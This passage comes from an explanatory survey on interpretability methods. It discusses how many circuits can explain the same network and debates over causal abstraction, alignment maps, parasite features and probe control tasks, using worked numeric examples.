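Méloux and colleagues then trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in the MNIST image dataset. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. This condition is easy to meet because the earlier layers, taken as a single circuit, reproduce their own output exactly. However, the count covers only the choices within a tiny part of the network, so we can learn little from it about how ambiguity grows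 with scale.

### Inputs outside the training data

If several circuits match a network on four inputs, it seems natural to try more inputs. Suppose a network computes XOR by two routes:

D = |x₁ − x₂| and S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

D and S both equal 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 for the other clean inputs. The network outputs 1 when D + S is above 0.5. A circuit containing only D and a circuit containing only S therefore both have zero error.

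The two circuits give different answers on the input (0, 10). D is 10 and S is −8, so the network and the D circuit answer 1, but the S circuit answers 0. On (0.5, 0.5), D is 0 and S is 1, so the S circuit agrees with the network and the D circuit doesn't. The network uses both routes, so neither circuit alone matches it on both inputs.

Experiments on XOR networks with two neurons per hidden layer gave similarly mixed results. When the network had trained on noisy inputs, neither fresh noise nor scaled inputs such as (0, 10) clearly separated the two best circuits. When it had trained on almost clean inputs, one circuit performed better under noise and another on scaled inputs. Some circuits outperformed the full network under noise.

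Almost clean training data leave a network's behaviour largely unconstrained on other inputs, so a ranking of circuits can depend on which region of inputs we test. We can still refute a claim that a circuit matches the network on every input by testing it on new ones, but a circuit that passes may fail on the next set.

### One task, one circuit?

Language model studies usually report one circuit per task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure can't return more than one. The procedure scores each connection on many examples and averages the scores, so if the model used different mechanisms for different examples, it would blend them.

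*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can closely reproduce the same behaviour. This is possible because there are many more subsets of connections than distinguishable results. As a simplified example, suppose 30 components each add between 0 and 1 to the score of an answer. They have about 1.07 billion subsets, but every total lies between 0 and 30. If we divide that range into 30,000 steps of 0.001, at least one step must contain the totals of more than 35,000 subsets. When the model's answer outscores the alternatives by a clear margin, such small differences don't change the output. The theorem shows that these circuits exist, but not how many there are or whether search methods find them.

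The size of a circuit's parts also affects how similar circuits appear. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with circuits made of single neurons. Component circuits overlapped a lot from one example to the next, but they also overlapped across unrelated tasks, largely because they contained the same feed-forward blocks. Neuron circuits were more specific to a task but varied between its examples. Similarity between component circuits may therefore reveal little about how a model performs a particular task.

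### Different circuits that transfer

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different circuits do the same job. The study used five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a simple copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, the model should predict D. The words came from one of five groups, four ranging from rare to common and one mixed as a control. Three samples from each group in each model gave 75 circuits.

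The search method ACDC tests connections one at a time. It replaces each connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the model's output barely changes.

In the largest model, circuits from the same word group differed almost as much as circuits from different groups. Their average overlap, measured as the connections in both circuits divided by the connections in either, was 0.39 within a group and 0.37 between groups. Word frequency therefore added little to the variation between repeated searches.

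Most circuits also worked on words from other groups. In the four larger models, average accuracy was 0.88 to 0.96 on a circuit's own group and 0.86 to 0.95 on the others. Connections found in at least three of the five groups alone recovered nearly all of this accuracy. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether they could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from a memorised table. Six models demonstrably used different components for the two rules. The components specific to one rule did not help with the other, whereas in the copying experiment the corresponding gains carried over at rates of 81% to 97%.

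Those percentages seem to measure the effect of adding every connection outside the core found in all five word groups, although the paper describes them as the effect of adding only connections found in one group. The reported gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper says elsewhere that connections found in one group contribute almost nothing. The test would still show that circuits transfer, but not that the connections unique to one group do.

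In the largest model, however, circuits did not always transfer easily. Circuits from the two groups of rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits from the more common groups were only 72% accurate on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Even so, the smaller, common-word circuits lack something the model needs for rarer words.

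The study also shows how much a circuit's score depends on how it is tested. Many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if any of them belongs to the circuit. Under this rule, the accuracy of the core found in all five groups was 0.22 to 0.85 higher than when only the selected connections were kept. A circuit can therefore look almost complete because the test restores connections that the search left out.

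### Different choices, different circuits

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analysis while keeping the model, GPT-2 small, and the task fixed. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The study varied seven choices:

- how the search scores connections;
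- what replaces the parts outside the circuit;
- which corrupted prompts supply the replacement values;
- how to measure the circuit's performance;
- how strict the threshold for choosing its size is;
- how to word the prompts;
- which seed selects the examples.

Of 15,840 combinations of options from published implementations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The mean was 14%, about 45 times what chance would give for circuits of the median size.

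A fixed program then wrote a short statement about each circuit, of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, giving the part of the network that dominated the circuit and the circuit's approximate size. Two randomly chosen combinations of choices gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Holding the performance measure constant, the most influential choice, reduced this to 59.4%. When the statement named only the dominant layers and both circuits had the same number of connections, the figure was 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

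The most common statement pointed to a large circuit dominated by early layers, and the next most common to a small circuit dominated by late layers. Mahale regards these as contradictory. They conflict if each circuit is the whole explanation, but the small one could be the final part of a larger circuit. Some of the disagreement may come from different choices about when to stop adding connections.

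Mahale also tested whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't functionally interchangeable, and presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
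|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a sequence | Identifying the indirect object |
| What varied | Input words, with the search settings fixed for each model | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Circuits compared | 75 | 7,561, of which 3,218 were distinct |
| Typical overlap | Average of 0.37 to 0.76 between word groups | Median of 0.04 |
| Agreement on individual examples | 78% to 93% in the four larger models | 60%, with a kappa of 0.015 |

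The agreement figures differ less than they appear to. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of examples even if their errors are unrelated (0.95² + 0.05²), and their kappa will be 0. With unrelated errors, the average accuracies in the Pythia study, 0.88 to 0.96, would produce agreement of about 79% to 92%, almost exactly the range that Bayat Makou and colleagues report. Their agreement figures therefore don't show that the circuits make the same mistakes, and a low kappa doesn't show that two accurate circuits use different mechanisms. Evidence for a shared mechanism in the Pythia models has to come from the transfer tests, the shared connections and the interventions.

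The studies also included circuits of very different quality. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own word group. A third of Mahale's circuits had 10 of the network's 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size were about 51% accurate. If the test only compares the scores of the two names, this is no better than guessing. More than half of Mahale's circuits came from a measure called comprehensiveness, which is how much removing a circuit harms performance. A circuit can score well on this measure without being able to perform the task by itself. These circuits don't all explain the behaviour equally well, so the differences between them are weak evidence about whether good circuits are interchangeable.

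Mahale's larger circuits are a better comparison. Their accuracy reached 95% and their agreement 92%, though kappa stayed below 0.05. They seem to do the task about equally well but fail on different examples. They could therefore be treated as equivalent explanations of how the model usually finds the right name, but not of why it makes a particular mistake.

A circuit also has no behaviour of its own until we decide what to put in place of the missing parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced those parts with values from corrupted prompts. When they used zeros instead, accuracy in the three largest models fell almost to chance. Mahale varied this choice, so two of Mahale's circuits might behave differently partly because their missing parts were replaced differently.

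The two studies are therefore compatible on most points. With one search method and fixed settings, changing the input words produced different circuits that mostly did the same job. Changing the method and settings produced circuits that differed in size, accuracy and content, and reporting only one of them would have hidden that variation. The studies do not show whether accurate circuits from different methods would also transfer. Researchers could test this by taking only the accurate circuits from Mahale's collection, filling their gaps in the same way, and trying them on new kinds of prompt. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the original study on Pythia-160M, one of the models that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, but had not done so as of August 2026.

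## Can interventions settle which algorithm a network runs?

Some of the 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit predicted different results when we changed a single neuron, so an experiment on that neuron could rule some of them out. Causal abstraction turns this idea into a general test. An algorithm matches a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. But researchers have to choose an alignment map, which pairs the algorithm's variables with parts of the network, and if they can choose any map, almost any algorithm passes.

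### Swapping a value between two inputs

In a task that psychologists call hierarchical equality, a person sees two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for two circles and two stars, and also for a circle with a star and a square with a heart. An obvious algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers yes if B₁ = B₂.

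Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that runs this algorithm. In a simplified version, the inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and there are four hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair, and the network outputs yes if the two sums are equal.

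Suppose we claim that h₁ and h₂ together represent B₁. To test this, we choose a base input and a source input. We run the algorithm on the base, but replace B₁ with the value it has for the source. Then we run the network on the base, replacing h₁ and h₂ with their values for the source.

| Run | Inputs | B₁, B₂ | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
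| Base | 0, 0, 1, 1 | yes, yes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes | yes |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | no, no | 1, 0, 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| Base after the swap | 0, 0, 1, 1 | no, yes | 1, 0, 0, 0 | no | no |

Both inputs originally had the answer yes, so the swap did more than carry the source's answer across.

The 16 possible inputs form 256 pairs of base and source. If we replace both h₁ and h₂ in the base run with their values from the source run, the network and the algorithm agree for every pair, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. If we claimed instead that h₁ alone represents B₁, the IIA would be 66%, and we would have to reject the claim.

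### Learning a rotation

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own few neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, therefore rotates the activation before swapping. For example, if the base activation is (3, 1) and the source activation is (1, 5), rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the first coordinate proportional to the sum of the two numbers and the second proportional to their difference. Swapping only the first coordinate and rotating back changes the base to (4, 2). Both neurons change, but the base takes on the source's sum of 6 and keeps its own difference of 2.

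DAS learns which rotation to use. The researcher decides how many rotated coordinates stand for each variable, generates many swaps, and uses the algorithm to compute the right answer after each one. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, while the network's weights stay fixed, to make the network give as many of these answers as possible. The researcher measures IIA on swaps that the training didn't include.

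In a network trained to do hierarchical equality, this group found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm, but did find a match after rotating the activations. The definition of causal abstraction, however, allows any map with an inverse, not only rotations. The inverse lets us return to ordinary activations after the swap.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow every invertible map, any algorithm matches any network perfectly under five conditions:

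- The inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
- The network is input-injective. Two different inputs never give the same activation at any layer.
- The network is output-surjective. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation from which the remaining layers produce that answer, without a tie.
- The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
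- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, or from earlier swaps of the same kind. Researchers normally use such swaps.

To see how the proof works, suppose the activation at some layer has two coordinates. We number the inputs and choose a map that replaces both coordinates with the input's number, so the activation for input 7 becomes (7, 7). This is possible because no two inputs share an activation. We let the first coordinate represent the algorithm's variable B₁. Since that coordinate contains the input's number, we can work out from it the value the algorithm gives B₁.

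Swapping in the first coordinate from input 12 gives (12, 7). No ordinary input produces this pair, so we can choose which activation it becomes when we undo the map. If the algorithm outputs "no" after this swap, we choose an activation from which the later layers also output "no", which output-surjectivity guarantees exists. Because the winning output wins without a tie, it also wins at nearby activations, so we have uncountably many to choose from. There are only countably many inputs and swaps, so we never run out of unused activations.

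The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer and uses the spare neuron to carry information about earlier variables. The resulting map is a kind of lookup table whose entries come from the algorithm. Swapping one algorithm for another would change the entries but leave the IIA at 100%, so this test can't be used to tell which algorithm the network runs.

### When a condition fails

The small network for hierarchical equality isn't input-injective, because all four hidden units are 0 for both (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). If an algorithm begins by copying x₁ and the base is (0, 0, 1, 1), swapping in x₁ from (0, 0, 1, 1) should leave the answer at yes, while swapping it in from (1, 1, 1, 1) should change the answer to no. The hidden units hold the same values for both sources, so the network gives the same answer after either swap, whatever map is used, and at least one swap must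 fail.

If a network isn't output-surjective, the layers after a certain point can't produce some answer, whatever activations they receive, so any swap that should produce that answer fails. Some language models may have tokens that no final activation can make the most likely output, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

If the inputs were not countable, ordinary activations might fill the available space and leave no room for the swapped combinations. An algorithm with ten successive steps may not fit into a network with three layers. If the network gets an ordinary input wrong, swapping that input's value with itself exposes the error, because the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives the same wrong output.

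The conditions are therefore real restrictions, but large language models probably come close to meeting most of them. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights are almost certainly input-injective if we ignore rounding. Rounding matters to the proof because a computer can store only finitely many activations, so in practice the number of unused activations is enormous but finite.

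### Maps that researchers can learn

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. One left the neurons as they were, one used a rotation or reflection, and one used a reversible neural network, in which every layer has an exact inverse.

One experiment tested a small three-layer network on hierarchical equality. With rotations as the maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell substantially in the third layer for algorithms that compute one or both of the equalities. A researcher might have concluded that the network no longer keeps those variables there. With reversible networks as the maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference disappeared. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

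For one algorithm, which began by copying the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible networks weren't powerful enough, since further experiments suggested that the activations contained the necessary information.

They also tested indirect object identification on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second half of the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Reversible networks reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet reversible networks could still match the algorithm to them after full training, though less accurately than before training.

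The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. The IIA for rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy, which is some evidence that rotations captured something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this inference intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

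Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names. The maps worked on new sentences with those names, but IIA was low when the names were new too. This suggests that the maps depended on particular names and did not capture a general variable for the order of the names.

The experiments leave researchers with the dilemma in the paper's title. If they allow complex non-linear maps, they learn little about the network from a high IIA. If they allow only linear maps, they assume that the network represents its variables linearly, which is one of the things they want to find out.

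### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers had already encountered a version of this problem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, that under a simple mapping account of computation, a physical system can trivially implement a computation. Suppose a rock passes through three slightly different states as it warms up, and a program passes through states A, B and A. If we map the rock's first and third states to A and its second to B, then on this account the rock has run the program.

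David Chalmers replied that a computation's states have several components. To implement the computation, a system must have a separate part for each component, and these parts must causally affect one another in the same way the components do. The rock fails this test because matching one sequence of states doesn't show how its parts would have responded to a different input.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument. A neural network does have separate parts, and the theorem's swaps test what would happen if one of them changed. The network still passes these tests, so causal requirements don't remove the problem if any mapping is allowed.

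The theorem is also narrower than Putnam's conclusion because it applies only to networks that already solve the task, which a rock does not. Under the theorem, only the choice between algorithms that give the same answers becomes trivial.

Other philosophers have proposed restricting the mapping itself. Some would allow only "natural" parts of a system to stand for variables. Others would first use an independent theory to decide what the system represents and then accept only mappings consistent with that decision. Geiger and colleagues point out that either restriction needs a justification beyond our ability to control the system, because even a very contrived mapping gives us that control.

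### The defence of causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues, who helped to develop causal abstraction, largely accept the theorem and respond by separating implementation from explanation. They say a network implements an algorithm if some suitable translation of its activations makes the two match under intervention. They are inclined to accept this definition even with no limit on the translation, but they don't think every true claim of implementation explains much.

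They illustrate this with another circuit for hierarchical equality. It computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and separately computes D₂, the final answer, from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on the output. We can still translate this circuit into the original algorithm by letting B₁ be D₁ and B₂ be whether D₁ and D₂ agree.

For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), D₁ and D₂ are both yes, so B₁ and B₂ are both yes. We set B₁ to no and leave B₂ alone. When we translate back, D₁ becomes no, and D₂ must agree with it, so D₂ also becomes no. The output changes as the algorithm predicts. D₁ had no effect on the output, which changed because the translation turned a change in D₁ into a change in D₂.

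Many people would deny that this circuit really runs the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this is because we usually expect a good explanation to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, we expect the child to solve it with arrows as well. The algorithm supports this prediction only if new inputs reach the same internal variables.

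Their defence gives up the idea that a high IIA on a fixed set of inputs can settle which algorithm explains a network's behaviour. The choice has to depend more on how well each algorithm predicts behaviour on new inputs. The failure with new names fits this view, because the map gave control over familiar sentences but not over similar ones. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate variables and could then predict how a model would behave on variants of a task.

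One of their replies is weaker. They say that Sutter and colleagues couldn't even learn the required maps with reversible networks. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other main algorithms.

The two sides also interpret the evidence about linear representation differently. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do this when they learn to repeat sequences, storing each symbol in an activation's direction and its position in the activation's size. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as a non-linear representation and Geiger and colleagues count as a linear feature with more than one dimension.

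### The dispute over subspace illusions

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that can mislead researchers when they rotate an activation's coordinates and swap the part along a chosen direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, u and v. The input determines whether u is −1 or 1, but later layers ignore u. Later layers would respond to a change in v, but v is 0 for every input.

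Swapping u or v alone between inputs has no effect on the output, but swapping the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) can change it. If the base is (u, v) = (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), this swap turns the base into (0, 1), and the output changes because v is no longer 0. The diagonal therefore seems to carry the variable, even though the output does not depend on u and v is the same for every input.

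*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether such a direction is faithful. Makelov and colleagues considered it unfaithful because it relies on the network's null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation can lie partly in the null space. For example, if the input moves u and v together along the diagonal, and later layers read only v, then the diagonal is a reasonable place to locate the variable, even though part of it is in the null space.

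Wu and colleagues' reply shows that a direction can use the null space without being an illusion. The first example remains just as misleading, because v varies there only when someone intervenes. Geiger co-authored both papers, so the dispute was not between separate camps.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues then found a more general form of the illusion. It requires one direction that separates inputs into two groups and another that steers the output, but no null space. A linear map can join the two directions even if the network doesn't, and they call the resulting variable a parasite feature.

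The constructed task pairs the gender of a sentence's subject with the number of its verb. The supposed algorithm uses a singular verb after "man" and a plural verb after "woman", a rule that no competent model of English follows.

Suppose an activation records gender as −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and number as −2 for singular and 2 for plural. "Man" is then (−1, −2) and "woman" is (1, −2). We now keep the gender coordinate but replace number with number minus twice gender. "Man" becomes (−1, 0) and "woman" becomes (1, −4). If we replace the gender coordinate of "man" with that of "woman", we get (1, 0), which is (1, 2) in the original coordinates. The model now prefers a plural verb, as the false algorithm predicts.

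The researchers prove when such a map exists. Let the two groups lie more than δ from zero on opposite sides of the separating direction. A swap between groups then moves the activation by more than 2δ in that direction. The map multiplies this movement by some number c and adds it to the steering direction. If ordinary activations extend at most m in the steering direction, and the output is sure to change once they pass a threshold s on the other side, then it is enough that

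2δc ≥ m + s.

But swaps within a group must not change the output. If members of a group differ by at most r along the separating direction, and every activation is at least g from the threshold, we also need rc < g. Some c meets both requirements if

g / r > (m + s) / (2δ).

Tight, well-separated groups therefore make parasite features easier to find, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

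The experiments used a map that rotates the activation and then applies an invertible linear map to two coordinates. On Pythia 1B, swapping gender through this map controlled the verb's number, and the effects were stronger than with a rotation alone. An algorithm in which gender determines the verb's number can't match the model exactly, because swapping a sentence's gender with itself changes nothing, and the model still prefers a singular verb after "woman". Checking the model's ordinary behaviour would show that the algorithm is wrong.

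Their addition experiment is more worrying, because the proposed algorithm gives the right answers. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that models might use a variable for carrying a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should give 81. Rotations couldn't find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map produced the predicted answers.

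The researchers then swept through the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed at each point. Whether a sum had a carry varied along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the perpendicular one. In a comparison task involving subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up. Removing the two coordinates from Llama lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%.

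A model can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the small drop doesn't prove that Llama never used these coordinates. Sutter and colleagues also used the carry direction to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which makes it harder to argue that the map had found the model's own mechanism for carrying. A real carry variable might still exist in a non-linear form.

Calling a feature parasitic takes some judgement. The definition requires the separating and steering directions to be causally independent, but the researchers define causal independence only informally. The independence is clear for gender and verb number, which have little to do with each other in English. It is less clear for carrying and adding ten, so the addition result depends more on the geometry and the removal test.

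### Activations outside their normal range

Each value in a swap comes from a real input, but a swap can combine values that no single input produces. In the first small network, h₁ and h₂ are never both 1, because x₁ can't be both larger and smaller than x₂. If we swap h₁ alone, both can become 1, and later layers then receive a total of 2, which no input produces. We may learn little about how the network normally works from how those layers respond.

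Satchel Grant and colleagues (2025) call these "divergent representations" and distinguish harmless cases from pernicious ones. A swap is harmless if it moves the activation only in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are otherwise inactive. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is pernicious because it makes v nonzero for the first time. The map in the 2025 theorem can also depend on unusual activations, because it sends swapped combinations to activations that no input had produced.

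Researchers could therefore check whether the activations after a swap resemble ordinary ones. This would expose many contrived maps, but it wouldn't catch every parasite feature. In the gender example, swapping "woman" into "man" gave (1, 2), which is also the activation for "women", so the model treats it normally and chooses a plural verb. The check might catch the opposite swap, which gives (−1, −6), because the number coordinate is three times its usual size. *Parasite Features* makes the same general point, that a swap can produce an activation the model ordinarily computes from other inputs.

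### Changes of representation that preserve an abstraction

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, assume that an abstraction already exists and ask how far we can change the representation without losing it. Their coordinates come in blocks, one per concept, and an intervention sets all the coordinates in a block at once.

Two kinds of change provably preserve every abstraction built on a given set of blocks. We can apply any invertible map within a block, however non-linear, and we can reorder the coordinates if we keep track of which concept they belong to. Any change that can't be built from these two breaks at least one abstraction.

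Mixing blocks can turn an intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value into one that sets it to a value that depends on another variable. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are binary. Let y₁ be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and let y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, and recovering x₁ requires both y₁ and y₂.

Mixing can still be harmless for a particular abstraction, because the theorem characterizes only the changes that are safe for every abstraction. Suppose a concept records only whether two bits in a block differ, and we flip both whenever a bit in another block is 1. Flipping both bits doesn't affect whether they differ, so the concept keeps its value.

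This suggests that linearity may be the wrong test for which maps are acceptable. The theorem allows complicated non-linear changes within a block but gives no general guarantee for even a simple linear mixture of two blocks. The translation that made D₁ seem to control the output was a mixture of D₁ and D₂, and the parasite feature was a mixture of gender and number. If researchers had independent reasons to treat the two variables in each pair as separate blocks, they could reject both maps. The theorem can't provide those reasons, because it takes the blocks as given.

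## When does a successful test confirm a representation rather than a label?

A supposed variable for carrying a one in Llama 3.1 8B passed a swap test, although removing it barely affected the model's addition. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a pass would have been if the model had no such variable. Bayes' rule makes this precise and shows which parts of a claim a successful test supports.

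### Odds that do not move

Let D₁ and D₂ be two decompositions and E the result of a test. By Bayes' rule,

P(D₁|E) / P(D₂|E) = [P(E|D₁) / P(E|D₂)] × [P(D₁) / P(D₂)].

The left side is the odds between the two decompositions after the test, the last factor is the odds before it, and the middle factor is the likelihood ratio. If the result is equally probable under both decompositions, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

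Suppose decompositions A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and a test result has a probability of 0.9 under A or B but 0.1 under C. If the result occurs, the three probabilities become about 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21. A researcher can correctly report that A has become much more probable, but B's probability has risen by the same factor, so A is still exactly twice as probable as B.

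*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using Bayes' rule in this way, with a prior that can favour sparse or modular explanations. Within an equivalence class, the prior alone then determines the final ranking, and more data of the same kind won't change it.

The likelihood ratio depends on how probable the result was beforehand under each account, so fitting the data afterwards is not enough. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy under an unrestricted alignment map does not favour one algorithm over another, because the result was almost certain whichever algorithm the network ran.

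### Assumptions that come along for free

Philosophers of science call a related puzzle the problem of irrelevant conjunction. If a hypothesis H entails a result E, then H together with any compatible assumption X also entails E. Observing E therefore raises the probability that H and X are both true, even if X has nothing to do with the experiment.

Let H be the claim that a certain direction separates positive from negative film reviews, and let E be the direction's success on a new batch of reviews. Let X be the claim that the network stores sentiment as a unit of its own. Suppose H has a probability of 0.4, X is true in a quarter of the cases where H is, and E has a probability of 0.5. After the success, the probability of H rises to 0.8, and the probability of "H and X" doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

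The success supports H, because the prediction came from H, but it gives no reason to add X to H rather than "not X". The probability of "H and not X" also doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6, and the probability of X given H is still only one quarter.

A test confirms a claim about representation only if the result would have been less likely had the claim been false. This is Poincaré's test for an indifferent hypothesis, with probabilities instead of strict entailment.

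### A direction for sentiment

Suppose a researcher finds a direction v in a language model's activations that separates positive from negative film reviews, and says that v represents sentiment. That statement contains several claims. None of the interpretability papers cited here applies Poincaré's distinction to neural networks, so the sorting in the table is an inference from his work.

| Claim | Kind | Result that would refute it |
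|---|---|---|
| The direction is v rather than −v | Indifferent | None |
| The direction is v rather than 3v | Indifferent | None |
| Its name is "sentiment" rather than "feature 7" | Indifferent | None |
| A linear probe can read sentiment from the activation | Substantive | The probe does no better than chance on new reviews |
| Moving the activation along v changes the sentiment of the output | Substantive | Adding v has no more effect than adding random vectors of the same length |
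| v also tracks sentiment in other kinds of text | Substantive | A threshold set on film reviews fails on restaurant reviews |
| Sentiment takes up only one dimension | Substantive | After the component along v is removed, a new probe still reads sentiment well |

The sign of v is arbitrary because we can reverse it everywhere at once. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2, 1), their dot product is 2. With −v it is −2, and we read a negative result as a positive review. Adding v to an activation is the same as subtracting −v. The scale is arbitrary too, since adding 3v once is the same as adding v three times.

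These choices are arbitrary only if no other constraint fixes them. For example, activations in an ordinary sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so a dictionary entry that is active for positive reviews can't be replaced by the vector pointing in the opposite direction.

The number of dimensions, however, stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. If the researcher's estimate of v is 10 degrees off, removing it leaves about 17% of the average difference between positive and negative activations. A new probe may then detect sentiment even though only one dimension carries it. The result counts against the claim of a single dimension only if more of the difference remains than errors of this size can explain.

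### When a name makes predictions

If the word "sentiment" is only a label for v, replacing it with "feature 7" changes no prediction. But the word usually adds predictions. Someone told that v represents sentiment will expect it to respond to the reviewer's opinion, and not to the film's genre or to particular words of praise. A test of v may not check these expectations.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with sentiment and topic in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If the two always change together in the data, what a method recovers won't correspond to either one separately. To test whether sentiment varies independently of topic, we need cases in which one changes and the other doesn't.

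If every positive review in the collection is of a comedy and every negative one is of a horror film, "sentiment" and "genre" give the same prediction for every review. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for each review, so even a million reviews would not change the odds between the two labels.

The test can distinguish sentiment from genre if it also includes positive reviews of horror films and negative reviews of comedies, for which the two accounts of v predict opposite results. Assume that v follows whichever property it represents 90% of the time. Each of these crossed reviews is then nine times as likely to fall on the sentiment side if v represents sentiment as if it represents genre. If eight out of ten do, and errors are independent, the odds shift towards sentiment by a factor of 9⁶, or about 530,000. The label "sentiment" is the same as before, but it is now supported by a test that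 could have favoured genre.

### Control tasks

Even the modest claim that a property is linearly readable needs a control, because a probe can score well by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe could succeed at this task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as part-of-speech accuracy minus control-task accuracy.

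A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer correctly predicted 97.3% of the real tags but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly affected its accuracy on the real tags.

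Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes could identify individual words more easily from the first layer. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which layer represents parts of speech better.

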